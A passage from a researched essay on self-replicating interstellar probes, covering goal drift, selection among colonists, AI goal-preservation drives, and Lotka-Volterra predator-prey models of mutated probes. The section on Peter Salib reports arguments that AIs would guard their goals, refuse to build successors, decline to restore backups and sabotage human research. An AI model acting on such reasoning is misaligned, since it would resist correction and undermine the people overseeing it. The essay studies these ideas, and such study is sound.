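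| Rival's speed advantage | Share of the rim, if it appears 500 light years out | Share of the rim, if it appears 25,000 light years out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1% | 21% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.3% |
| One part in a trillion | 0.0002% | 0.00003% |

A rival that appears early with a modest advantage can therefore take a large part of the galaxy without attacking anyone. The originator's precautions might give a rival that advantage. In the 2012 scheme described earlier, with hops of 100 light years, each generation takes about 11,000 years. Building 63,000 watchers before launching the next probes would add 48 years to each generation, or about 0.4 per cent. A rival that skipped the watchers and appeared 500 light years out would end up with about 14 per cent of the rim. Building the watchers after the launch would avoid the delay, but the probes they were meant to check would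 already have left.

### Racing first and spending later

The last row of the table shows the main weakness in Hanson's argument. A lineage with aims that use a lot of resources can behave exactly like the greediest colonist until there is no more territory to win, then turn its systems to those aims.

Carrying a goal for later would add little to a probe's mass. A probe needs vast stores of data on navigation and manufacturing, and instructions about what to do afterwards would be a tiny addition to them. The data are a small part of the probe's mass, most of which is engines, fuel, shielding and tools. Suppose the extra instructions slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Crossing 100,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years, and the probe would arrive about 30 seconds late. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. Over an unlimited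 distance even this delay would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach.

This largely answers the worry that selection must remove every goal except expansion from a lineage. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly concedes that colonists could divert a small fraction of resources at oases far behind the edge and still stay competitive for a long time.

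But patience creates a difficulty when goals can drift, because a postponed goal has no effect for thousands of generations. An error that damages the engine slows or kills the lineage, but an error in the instructions about what to do at the end leaves the lineage travelling just as fast and is passed on. Nothing in the race would reveal the loss, so the originator would have to rely entirely on accurate copying. Selection also slightly favours lineages that delay stopping, because they claim a few more systems. A race-first strategy can beat greedy competitors, but it gives the originator's goals the least protection while nobody can supervise the probes.

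### Selection among those who launch

Selection may also act on the willingness to colonise. Suppose advanced machines disagree about whether to colonise blindly, by sending probes to places from which no resources or news can ever come back. Those that think it worthwhile found colonies, which inherit that view and found more colonies. If 90 of 100 machines settle only their own system and the other ten settle 1,000 systems each, the ten will hold 10,000 of the 10,090 occupied systems, or 99 per cent.

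*The Great Filter* similarly argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate are eventually outnumbered by others. Hanson (2003) used this argument against the futurist Robert Bradbury, who thought that advanced life would naturally come to prefer staying invisible and not spreading. Hanson replied that without unified control over the whole universe, nobody controls evolution, and the preferences that last are those whose holders leave the most descendants.

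This reasoning predicts which machines will occupy most of the universe, but not what any one machine will choose. A cautious machine can know that bolder ones will outnumber it and still prefer to stay at home. It might also expand because it expects a bolder machine to take the territory otherwise. The size of the selection effect is unclear because it depends on how much the machines differ and how faithfully their colonies inherit their views on expansion.

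Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the same Oxford institute, points out that Hanson's settlers go through many because they make short hops, while a species that launches directly at very distant targets goes through few, which gives competition less time to work. Long hops would further protect the originator by reducing the number of times a blueprint is copied. Hanson rules out this option in his later chapter by assuming that no seed could reliably and rapidly cover a million light years in one voyage, and that stopping often is the fastest way to travel a long distance.

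### Coexistence, replacement or one winner

Speed decides who reaches an empty system first, but who ends up holding it also depends on whether the first arrivals can defend it. Hanson assumes that they usually can, because even a moderately developed colony could draw on a whole system's resources for defence, whereas an attacker has to bring everything across interstellar space. Conquest would take more resources than the system was worth, although long-range weapons that destroyed a colony without capturing it might require few.

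On these assumptions, faster lineages gradually replace slower ones at the frontier, while each system in the settled interior belongs to whoever stayed behind when the wave passed. Staying behind doesn't help a lineage compete at the frontier, so selection works weakly against it and has little influence on what those who stay want. Hanson concludes that their behaviour could be somewhat arbitrary, and that it would shape the region long after the wave had passed. This is the fragmentation hypothesis without a war, since neighbouring systems pursue different ends and none can profitably take over the others.

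Competition could also produce larger groups. Hanson expects an intense race to favour cooperating "threads", lines of colonists and their descendants who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. In March 1998 the programmer Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between the threads' regions, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said that someone would have to work out a model.

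If destroying a colony takes few resources, peaceful coexistence is less likely. One possible result is territories with empty borders, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's simulations. Another is a mixed population of predators and prey, which *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) explores with equations from ecology.

For a single lineage to win, lineages with different goals must never get a start. Hanson thinks this would take a strong and stable central government that kept all colonists close to one standard personality, with each of them policing its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. The beginning would be the critical time, because the home system is still growing quickly and can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overrun a deviant colony. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, it can no longer catch up with a colony that has left,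 and it permanently loses control of the frontier.

Hanson doubted that humans would coordinate this well. Humanity would begin its expansion with many competing personalities, whereas a machine copying itself would begin with only one. His conditions for selection include enough variation between colonists and enough stability for descendants to resemble their ancestors. The machine's copies would be stable but would hardly vary, so drift would have to produce the differences that selection needs. Hanson's forecast is therefore less likely to apply to such a machine than to us. Even for us, he claimed only at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

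If each hop covers 100 light years and one copy in a billion is faulty, about one probe in a million at the far side of the galaxy would carry a change. If changed lineages were no faster than the rest and no lineage could capture an occupied system, the machine would lose at most about 100,000 systems out of 100 billion. It would lose a fifth of the rim only if a rival with a 1 per cent speed advantage arose within 500 light years of home. That volume contains about 1.5 million stars, so at one copy per star the chance of even one faulty copy there is about 0.15 per cent. If one copy in a thousand were faulty instead, the same volume would contain about 1,500 faulty copies.

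## Whether an AI that guards its goals would refuse to send copies (2001 to 2024)

An originator might lose a few star systems or a large part of the galaxy to a drifted lineage. Whether that risk would stop an artificial intelligence from launching probes depends on what the AI wants and what it would have if it stayed at home. Writers on AI came to this question by asking what almost any intelligent machine would try to do, whatever its goals. Two of their answers were that it would try to keep its goals from changing and that it would try to get more resources. These aims conflict if sending out copies risks goal drift.

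### Colonies as competitors

In November 2001 the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, discussed an article that put the energy needed for interstellar travel at 1.5 × 10²⁶ joules. Robert Bradbury, the futurist whom Hanson later tried to persuade that advanced life would spread, did not see this as much of an obstacle. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so a civilisation that captured all its star's light could supply that energy in under a second. In a message that Hixson (2001) quotes in *Macrolife*, Bradbury thought it far more likely that civilisations frown on colonies because colonies tend to become competitors. That August he had already suggested that a Matrioshka brain, a computer built in shells around a star to use all its energy, might forbid interstellar colonisation.

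Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied the same day. He found the idea new and interesting but suspected that Bradbury was projecting the habits of warring human tribes onto machines. He saw no reason why minds would split into hostile parts, or why distance in time would make this worse. If a long enough delay in communication did split any mind this way, he wrote, every superintelligence would have a strong reason to pack itself into the smallest possible space instead of colonising the universe. Even if small differences in goals built up, he expected the central mind to count the result as a net gain.

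He then set out what would have to be true for Bradbury to be right:

- Matter and energy do not run short. A mind would then have little reason to explore except, if it was benevolent, to rescue civilisations that had not yet built superhuman intelligence.
- Nothing gets round the speed of light.
- A mind expects any sufficiently distant offspring to diverge enough to be slightly worse than ideal, and would rather have no offspring than a slightly flawed one.
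- Other civilisations are unlikely enough to become competitors that creating a colony is the greater danger.
- No probe without an independent mind could deal with such civilisations.
- Once a mind has split, the fragments go on splitting.

Yudkowsky required all these conditions to hold for virtually every superintelligence, whereas a forecast about one machine needs them to hold only for that machine. Even so, the first and third are hard to meet. A machine that could use more matter and energy has something to gain from other stars, and it would be odd for it to prefer no offspring to one that is nearly right. Yudkowsky's example was an offspring that demanded a share of a resource that is unique in the universe.

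Bradbury answered the next day that how well agents solve problems depends on how much autonomy they have. A Mars rover that had to ask Houston how to get round each rock would progress very slowly. This explains why an originator would give its probes autonomy, but a rover that chooses its own way round a rock is still going where Houston wants. Autonomy makes drift possible, but something else has to change the probe's goals.

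### Why a machine would protect its goals

Yudkowsky's third condition assumes that a mind cares whether its offspring share its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a general reason to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency.

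*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation Omohundro gave in March 2008, explains why a machine would guard its goals. A system that can change its own software can improve its performance for the whole of its future, but a change that slightly alters its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro's example is a machine that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted. A machine that foresees this will study itself carefully before changing anything, state its goals clearly and guard the statement. He expected it to express them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the machine wants it.

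Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will revise its intermediate goals all the time as it learns. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the intuition with a question: would you accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill the people you love?

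The argument assumes that the agent cares about the future and about what happens in the world. Omohundro points out that a chess machine whose goal was to raise the number in its own record of wins could simply change the number. The agent must also know what its goals are and be able to foresee what a change would do to them. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what they value. He adds that some people choose to change, for instance by having a child whom they expect to love but do not yet care about. An agent may also have every reason to prevent a change and still fail.

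Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goals to save storage, but this would hardly matter to a probe, since instructions take up so little of its mass. Deliberately changing goals for the sake of a bargain is more relevant. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show this to others to deter attacks. Bostrom notes that agents could also make keeping promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Two lineages whose goals had already diverged could use this to make a truce that neither would want to break. The split might then do the originator less harm than a war among its descendants would.

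### Replacing an agent and adding one

Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly concerned with an agent changing itself. A machine that rewrites its own goals may leave nobody to pursue the old ones, but a machine that launches a probe still has its own goals, whatever the probe goes on to do. *The Basic AI Drives* is sometimes summarised as claiming that a rational agent should never modify itself into one with different goals, for example in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). This does not imply that a rational agent should never create another agent with different goals. People often benefit from hiring staff and trading with strangers whose goals differ from their own.

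Because a drifted probe matters to the originator only through its effects, goal preservation can support two opposite policies. An originator might refuse to launch because a drifted copy could work against what it wants. Or it might launch because faithful copies will do what it wants in places it cannot reach, and put great effort into keeping them faithful. On Bostrom's account, the second policy would be more attractive to a software agent than to a person. A software agent can duplicate itself exactly, so it need not care much about any particular body, and he suggests that continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival means for it. If so, a galaxy of faithful probes would be a very secure way to survive.

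The argument for acquiring resources also favours sending copies. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy as things that help with almost any goal. Bostrom applies this to von Neumann probes. An agent that can build them can gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, starting from a single successful probe. Because this takes so little from the agent, even resources of marginal value are worth collecting. He argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still want the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that plan the best use of the planet and ever stronger defences around it.

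The phrase "single successful probe" assumes that the probe's descendants stay useful to the originator. Bostrom says little about drift here, but he makes a related point in a note to his discussion of technology. He writes that a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide policy for everyone, might refrain from developing some technologies if it was not certain that it would remain stable. These are technologies that threatened its stability or would make a break-up worse. His examples are technologies that would help rebels or make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, and self-replicating probes could do both.

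### When the risk outweighs the gain

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the chance that launching creates a harmful rival. Let G be the gain if it doesn't and L the loss if it does, both measured against staying at home. On average, launching is worth (1 − p)G − pL, so the originator does better to stay at home when

pL > (1 − p)G

The risk deters a launch when p is greater than G/(G + L). If p is 0.1, L has to be more than nine times G. If p is 0.001, L has to be more than 999 times G, and if p is one in a million, L has to be about a million times G.

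L should be measured against staying at home, so comparing a flawed expansion with a perfect one overestimates it. Suppose an AI wants the whole galaxy and a drifted lineage takes a tenth of it. The AI would have had none of those stars if it had stayed at home, so it has lost nothing by launching and has gained the other nine tenths. L is zero whenever a rival takes only stars that the originator would never have used. If faithful probes hold the rest, L is negative and no value of p can make staying at home better.

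L is large in two kinds of case. A rival might attack the originator's home, as Sagan and Newman feared, or it might do something the originator wants to prevent, as Omohundro's book-lover would want to prevent book burning. In the second case, the originator can end up worse off than if there had been no probes anywhere, even if nothing happens to its home.

The same algebra applies to shares of the galaxy as well as to probabilities. Suppose, pessimistically, that every probe with a faulty blueprint became a rival. If one copy in a billion were faulty and each hop covered 100 light years, rivals would hold at most about one system in a million. The originator would regret launching only if each of those systems did about a million times as much harm as a system held by faithful probes did good.

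### Different goals, different answers

How large L is compared with G depends on the originator's goals. The simplest originator has an open-ended goal and values each new system equally, however many it already has. Its home is one system and the galaxy has about 100 billion, so even if a rival took everything, including its home, L would be only a hundred-billionth of G. Although it seems reckless, this originator would launch unless it was practically certain of disaster, because it values every other system as much as its home.

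Impatience would not necessarily stop such an originator from launching probes. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares less about events the further in the future they are would discount the resources needed to send a probe in 100 million years by the same proportion as the resources the probe would gather. Drift may even make impatience a reason to launch, because the first gains come from nearby stars and most of the rivals that drift creates would appear only after many generations.

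The result is different if a rival could fill the galaxy with something the originator hates. If a system in a rival's hands did as much harm as a faithful one did good, L would be about equal to G, and the originator would launch if p was below a half. If the harm was a thousand times as great, a p of 0.001 would be just enough to deter the originator.

Risk aversion also lowers the threshold. Suppose each doubling of the originator's resources is worth half as much to it as the doubling before. If the first doubling is worth half a unit, the next is worth a quarter, and gaining the whole galaxy is worth about one unit. Losing half of its home system takes away one unit, losing half of what remains takes away two more, and so on. A rival that halved the home system ten times, leaving about a thousandth of it, would take away 1,023 units. This originator would stay at home if p was above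 one in 1,024.

Suppose an originator mainly wants to survive at home. If it launches no probes, there is a chance h that something destroys it. Launching would remove this danger but create a chance p that a rival destroys it instead, so it should launch only if p is less than h. If h is 1 per cent and the extra defences from launching would remove only a tenth of the danger, p has to be below about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom's home-loving superintelligence would therefore expand only if its probes posed less danger than its new defences removed.

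Bostrom's example of an easily satisfied goal is "to make 32 paperclips". Even this might lead to unlimited expansion, he argues, because the agent could always use more resources to check that it had really made 32. His argument assumes that acquiring those resources has no relevant downside, and a risk of rivals is such a downside. If the agent is already sure to within one part in a billion, all the resources of the galaxy can add no more than a billionth to its confidence. A rival that might destroy the paperclips would therefore deter it even if p was only slightly above one in a billion. But if the goal is only to have made 32 paperclips at some time, a rival cannot undo that, and L is zero again.

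| What the originator wants | What the rival does | L compared with G | Risk deters a launch if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many systems as possible | Takes everything, including home | A hundred-billionth | 99.999999999% |
| As many systems as possible | Fills the galaxy with equal and opposite harm | Equal | 50% |
| To survive at home, where it otherwise faces a 1% danger | Destroys home | 99 times | 1% |
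| More resources, but with strong risk aversion | Leaves a thousandth of home | 1,023 times | 0.1% |
| 32 paperclips to go on existing | Destroys them | About a billion times | One in a billion |

The deterrence hypothesis therefore seems most plausible for machines with modest goals. Those machines already had less reason to expand, so the hypothesis is less useful as a reason to expect little expansion. A machine with large ambitions would have to fear something worse than losing to be deterred.

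### Waiting for better copying

The model allows only two choices, launching now or never launching. An originator could also wait until it could copy itself more reliably. Launching now must then be compared with using the whole galaxy later, so every star that a rival takes is a real loss.

Suppose the originator expects to use the galaxy for 10 billion years, which is worth G, and that launching now has a probability p of creating a rival that would take all of it. Launching now is then worth (1 − p)G. If waiting a million years would make rivals practically impossible, waiting is worth 0.9999G, since it gives up only a ten-thousandth of the time. The originator should wait if p is above one in 10,000. If the rival would take only a hundredth of the galaxy, the threshold rises to one in 100. An ambitious machine that would never be deterred permanently might still wait a very long time,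 and until it launched, an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from one that was permanently deterred.

An agent loses little by waiting only if nobody else takes the stars in the meantime. Bostrom notes that an agent which starts late may find that others have already secured everything within reach. Other expanders also make staying at home worse, and because G and L are both measured against staying at home, this raises G or lowers L. If a stranger's probes would destroy the originator's home anyway, a rival that did the same would cause no extra loss. A slightly drifted descendant would probably also be better than a stranger, because it would still want much of what the originator wanted. Yudkowsky's fourth condition was meant to exclude such competition by assuming that other civilisations were unlikely enough to ignore.

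An originator rarely knows whether anyone else is out there. If it believes that others have a 10 per cent chance of destroying it at home, and that expansion would protect it, then under the survival rule it should launch as long as p is below 10 per cent. But expansion might also alert something dangerous that would otherwise have missed it. Bostrom accepts that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the case for expansion in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

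### An AI that fears its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered the related question of whether an AI would make itself more capable. Most accounts of AI risk assume that it would. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in 2023), Salib argued that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens people. The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He found that under certain designs an AI devoted to making paperclips might hold back from creating a more powerful system, which could take the resources the first AI needed. Salib thought Gans had relied on two debatable assumptions: that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could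 not solve the problem of controlling them. A simple probe built only to gather resources would be rather like one of these narrower systems.

Salib's argument depends on how developers train current AI. They reward a system according to a formula, but the system may learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward during training. He describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI that trained a successor with its own reward formula could not be sure that the successor would learn the same goals. It also could not copy its goals directly, because they are spread through billions of numbers that nobody knows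 how to read.

This part of the argument applies only weakly to probes, because a probe does not have to be better than its parent. The parent can copy the billions of numbers without understanding any of them, just as von Neumann's copier duplicates a description without interpreting it. The difficulty returns if the originator redesigns its probes for the journey or if the probes keep learning on the way.

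Salib's point about exact copies is more troubling. Suppose an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself. A perfect copy would also want to bend as much metal as possible itself, so it would compete with the original. Error correction would not help, because there is no copying error to fix. An AI with such a goal would gain nothing directly from its probes' work and would face competition from them from the first generation. It would have reason to launch them only if it could make them send something home. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does and not for what others do.

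Salib gives the goal as "maximize the metal that AI1 bends". If "AI1" is a name for the original machine, a copy with this goal would work for the original. The copy becomes a competitor only if the goal means "the metal that I bend", because "I" refers to a different machine in each copy. Training also might not produce this selfish version. An AI that was the only one bending metal during its training would earn the same reward whether it cared about its own bending or about bent metal in general. Salib's keys and chests illustrate how training can fail to separate two such goals. An AI that noticed the problem could also rewrite the goal before launching its probes, for example by giving every probe credit for all the metal bent anywhere. Salib accepts that the goals would then match perfectly, though a selfish originator would not want to give its probes that goal unless the probes served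 it.

### Salib's critics

Salib also posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on controlling AI, where readers raised several objections. One noted that people already improve themselves safely with medication and practice, and that an AI could begin with faster processors or a built-in calculator and use what it learned to attempt riskier changes. Another thought an AI would easily find ways to become much more capable without building a successor to take charge, such as training many narrow systems to act as its "fingers". Salib agreed that some improvements are safer, but replied that these were less likely to transform the AI's abilities and that he was concerned with changes that could alter its goals in unplanned ways.

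An originator could take the same gradual approach by testing its probes at home. At three years per replication, a lineage would reach 1,000 generations in 3,000 years, as many as it would need to cross the galaxy in hops of 100 light years. If a billion test copies produced no rival, the originator could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of rivals was below three per billion copies. But a runaway probe would do the most damage at home, and the test would not show how thousands of years alone between the stars might change a probe's goals.

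A third reader proposed keeping the copies short-lived and forbidding them to copy themselves, so that none could stray far from the original. This suits an AI that needs extra workers for a research project, but an AI sending probes to other stars would give up the growth that made self-replicating probes attractive.

A fourth suggestion was to make small changes, check each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had already changed would not want to go back. That is a good reply when an AI modifies itself, because the altered system would have to restore the backup. An originator that sends out probes remains unaltered and can switch off a faulty one nearby, but Salib's reply applies in full once a probe is light years away.

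Salib expects an AI's refusal to be temporary. He distinguishes three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved system so that it shares its creator's goals. An AI that learned alignment before it could improve itself would have no reason to wait. But he argues that recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so an AI would most likely understand the risk, become able to improve itself, and then pause until it had solved alignment. He predicts that, if the AIs could decide, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. By the same reasoning, probes would delay copying themselves until copying became reliable.

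He also considers whether AIs that each wanted to hold back might be forced into a race. He thinks they could avoid one more easily than people can, because the first such AIs would be few and might be able to show each other their code, or predict one another if they were exact copies. This could help several AIs on one planet agree not to launch, but it is little help against an undetected AI around another star.

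The usual view is still that capable AIs would improve themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-improvement among the goals that are useful for almost any other goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways we would like. This is compatible with AIs wanting to keep their own goals.

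Salib supposed that cautious AIs might go further and sabotage human research, so that nobody built anything more powerful. One commenter doubted that this would be stable and asked what would happen afterwards. The question is harder for an originator that stays at home, because it has to keep choosing to stay for as long as it exists, while launching takes only one decision. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its mind each century, the chance that it would still be at home after a million years would be about 0.005 per cent. Goal preservation would not prevent this, because a machine could keep the same goals and still launch if its estimate of p fell.

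## Predator and prey models of mutated probes (2005 to 2022)

The estimate that an originator would lose at most one system in a million to faulty copies depended on the assumption that no lineage could capture a system another lineage already held. A lineage that fed on other probes would violate that assumption. The Nadj family foresaw such cannibals in 1982 but did not work out how they would affect the expansion as a whole.

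### Chyba and Hand's food chain

The astrobiologists Chyba and Hand devoted one paragraph of *Astrobiology* (2005), a review of the field, to the question. They criticized estimates of how fast probes would fill the galaxy for relying too heavily on exponential reproduction and ignoring ecology. Machines that copy themselves and evolve might start to prey on one another and form a food chain. By the standard equations of ecology, this would slow their population growth, and so their spread through the galaxy. Chyba and Hand credited the idea to the biologist S. R. Palumbi.

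They also warned against assuming that such machines would keep the behaviour their designers wanted, because things that evolve change to suit their immediate needs. They did no calculation, and doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers to put into one.

Chyba and Hand claimed only that predation would slow the expansion. Later writers also considered the stronger claim that predators would leave too few probes for us to notice. An originator cares instead about how many of its own faithful probes would survive.

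### Could predators catch the frontier?

Wiley objected that predators can only thin out prey they can catch. He assumed that probes meet only inside star systems, because one probe could hardly chase down another in interstellar space at a tenth of the speed of light. The original probes move outward at top speed, stop only to copy themselves, and send the copies on into the half of the sky that faces away from home. Predators also have to stop to copy themselves, so a predator that appears some way behind the frontier stays behind it. Wiley compared the expansion to bacteria growing in a dish. The predators' disc starts later, so it is always smaller than the originals' disc.

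This depends on the predators travelling as fast as their prey and stopping for as long. A predator that skipped some stops could catch up, and how soon depends on how long the prey pause. In the 2012 scheme described earlier, with hops of 100 light years, the frontier moves at ten elevenths of probe speed, so a predator that never stopped would have to travel 11,000 light years to close a gap of 1,000. With hops of 5 light years, where building takes twice as long as flying, it would have to travel only 1,500. Wiley answers that a predator that skips so many stops makes few copies of itself, so it can attack the frontier in only one direction.

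*Spreading speeds for multidimensional reaction-diffusion systems of the prey-predator type* (2019) covers a similar race, in which both populations spread through space. A predator that cannot live without its prey cannot spread faster than the prey does. A slower predator falls further and further behind, and a faster one ends up travelling close behind the prey's front. This supports Wiley even where predators are quick. However, such equations treat a population as a continuous fluid, so there is always a little prey ahead of the predators. A real frontier might consist of a handful of probes around one star, and a predator that arrived before they launched could end that branch of the expansion.

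Predators are more dangerous to their prey when they have another source of food. *Bistability induced by generalist natural enemies can reverse pest invasions*, a 2015 study of pest control, models such predators. Under some conditions they spread into territory the pest has not reached, stay there in large numbers and stop the invasion. A mutated probe that could still mine asteroids would be a predator of this kind.

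Wiley conceded that predators could leave gaps in the spread of faithful probes. If a predator arises on one side of home, faithful probes may never reach the region beyond it, which he called a "predator shadow". Enough predators on all sides could confine the faithful probes altogether. He thought this unlikely because it would take many separate mutations, and he expected good engineering to make even one rare.

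If predators are no faster than the original probes, a shadow should be narrow. An original that travels straight from home to a system arrives no later than a predator, because the predator's ancestors passed through the place where the mutation happened, and that route is at least as long. Closing off a wide region would take many predators or faster ones.

Another of Wiley's concessions should worry an originator more. The galaxy has an edge, so the originals eventually run out of places to flee to. He wrote that if the predators were perfectly lethal and the originals perfectly defenceless, the predators would destroy every probe that still served the mission, though he asked why anyone should assume such extremes. But reaching the far side before the predators would not much help a machine that wanted to use the galaxy for billions of years afterwards.

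### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Astronomers borrowed a pair of equations from the 1920s to find out what happens behind the frontier. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* recounts how the mathematician Vito Volterra devised them to explain fish catches in three Adriatic ports. He pictured big fish colliding at random with small ones, as molecules collide in a gas, and eating some of them. Alfred Lotka had already reached the same equations from studying chemical reactions.

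Let x be the number of original probes (the prey), y the number of predators, and dx/dt the rate at which x changes.

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

- αx is the growth of the originals. Each one copies itself at the rate α, so left alone they multiply exponentially.
- βxy is the originals' losses. Predators and prey meet at random, so doubling either number doubles the meetings. β measures how often a meeting ends in a kill.
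- δxy is the number of new predators built out of the victims. If a predator needs the parts of several victims to make one copy of itself, δ is smaller than β.
- γy is the number of predators that wear out.

These predators eat only the original probes. When originals are plentiful, the predators multiply and eat them faster than the originals can copy themselves. The originals become scarce, the predators die off, the originals recover, and the cycle starts again.

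The two populations can also be in balance. The number of predators stays constant when δx = γ, so x = γ/δ. The number of originals stays constant when α = βy, so y = α/β. The number of originals at this balance therefore depends only on how well the predators breed and how long they last. If the originals copied themselves twice as fast, the balance would have twice as many predators but the same number of originals.

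### Forgan's 500 stars

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied these equations to a network of 500 stars. He scattered the stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy, roughly the region astronomers consider most suitable for life. He joined them with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every star with the least total length and no loops. Each star had its own populations of original probes and predators, and some of each left for neighbouring stars. The number leaving was proportional to the population and the probes' speed, inversely proportional to the distance, and multiplied by an outflow constant, which was 0.001 in the main run.

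He also limited the growth of the original probes by changing their growth term to αx(1 − x/K), where K is the carrying capacity, the largest number a system can support. This is logistic growth, which is nearly exponential while x is small and stops when x reaches K.

Forgan counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years. In the notation used above, his values were α = 0.6, β = 1.333, δ = 1, γ = 1 and K = 20. He began with 1,800 originals and 1,000 predators at one star and none at the others.

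He first tested the equations on a single star. Without a carrying capacity, the two populations rose and fell every 8.6 million years. With those values, the original probes would swing between roughly 320 and 2,300, so hundreds would remain even at the low points. With the carrying capacity, the swings died away and both populations settled. Solving the equations near the balance point shows that the swings shrink to about a third of their size every 67 million years.

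The full network behaved much the same way. Probe populations at every star went through damped oscillations with a period of 9.17 million years, which began a little later at stars the probes reached later. Forgan then cut the outflow constant from a thousandth to a billionth. Stars now filled slowly, and how each one developed depended on its neighbours. The network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but its totals were very similar to those of the main run.

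If we ignore migration, both populations end up steady. The predators hold steady when x = γ/δ = 1, or 1,000 originals per star, which is 5 per cent of the carrying capacity of 20,000. The originals hold steady when 0.6 × (1 − 1/20) = 1.333y, so y is about 0.43, or 430 predators per star. Predation has cut the total number of probes to about a fourteenth of the carrying capacity.

A cut of that size would not hide the probes. There would still be 1,000 originals around every star, or a hundred trillion across a hundred billion stars. To leave fewer than one per star, predators would have to reduce the originals by a factor of more than 20,000. Forgan concluded that predation is in effect no solution to the Fermi paradox. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, still cites his result as the answer to the idea, but applies it to Sagan and Newman's suggestion that some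 civilisations built hunting probes on purpose. Forgan's model fits that case less well, since a deliberately built hunter would presumably hunt better than the ones he modelled.

In his model, each predator destroys only one and a third originals in a million years, even with 1,000 of them in the system. Because the equilibrium number of originals is γ/δ, a predator that turned prey into new predators a thousand times as fast would reduce the originals to one per star. At still higher rates, the equilibrium falls below one per star, which means that some systems would have none.

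Forgan varied the originals' copying rate from star to star, then the carrying capacity, then the migration. The populations sometimes oscillated instead of holding a steady balance, but large numbers of originals always survived. Universe Today quotes him as finding this true "regardless of the assumptions I made about how 'hungry' the predators were". In the runs he describes in the article, however, the predators' own birth and death rates stay fixed, and those rates set the balance. His case that predators leave plenty of originals is therefore weaker than it looks, at least against predators that strike more than once every few hundred thousand years.

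Even very efficient predators of the kind Forgan modelled would struggle to wipe out the original probes everywhere. After eating the last original in a system, they would starve, at an average age of a million years, and originals from a neighbouring star could then move back in. The number of systems occupied at any one time would depend on whether originals arrived faster than predators followed them, which Forgan did not test in his simulations.

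### Predators that can also mine

In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), three physicists at Yangzhou University, objected to the assumption that predator probes would starve without prey. Unlike foxes, which die without rabbits, a mutated probe could probably still make copies of itself from asteroids, as its ancestors did. A mutation that makes it prey on other probes is unlikely to remove that ability at the same time.

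In their account, sensible designers would have probes recognize slightly altered copies as their own kind, so that small errors did not lead them to eat each other. A probe becomes a predator only when a mutation breaks this recognition, and it then treats the originals as raw material.

Their equations add two terms to the basic pair:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The term Ay is the growth that predators get from mining, without preying on other probes. The term Bx is mutation, which turns originals into predators at the rate B. Chen and colleagues require A to be larger than γ, so that predators can mine and copy themselves faster than they wear out. Their example values are α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, with no particular unit of time.

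Dividing the first equation by x gives the originals' growth rate, α − B − βy, which is 0.99 − 0.5y with the example values. This is negative when y exceeds 1.98, so two predators are enough to make the originals decline. In the basic model, that decline would eventually starve the predators and let the originals recover. Here the predators grow at a rate of at least A − γ = 0.75 even with no prey, so their number never falls back below 1.98 and the originals never recover.

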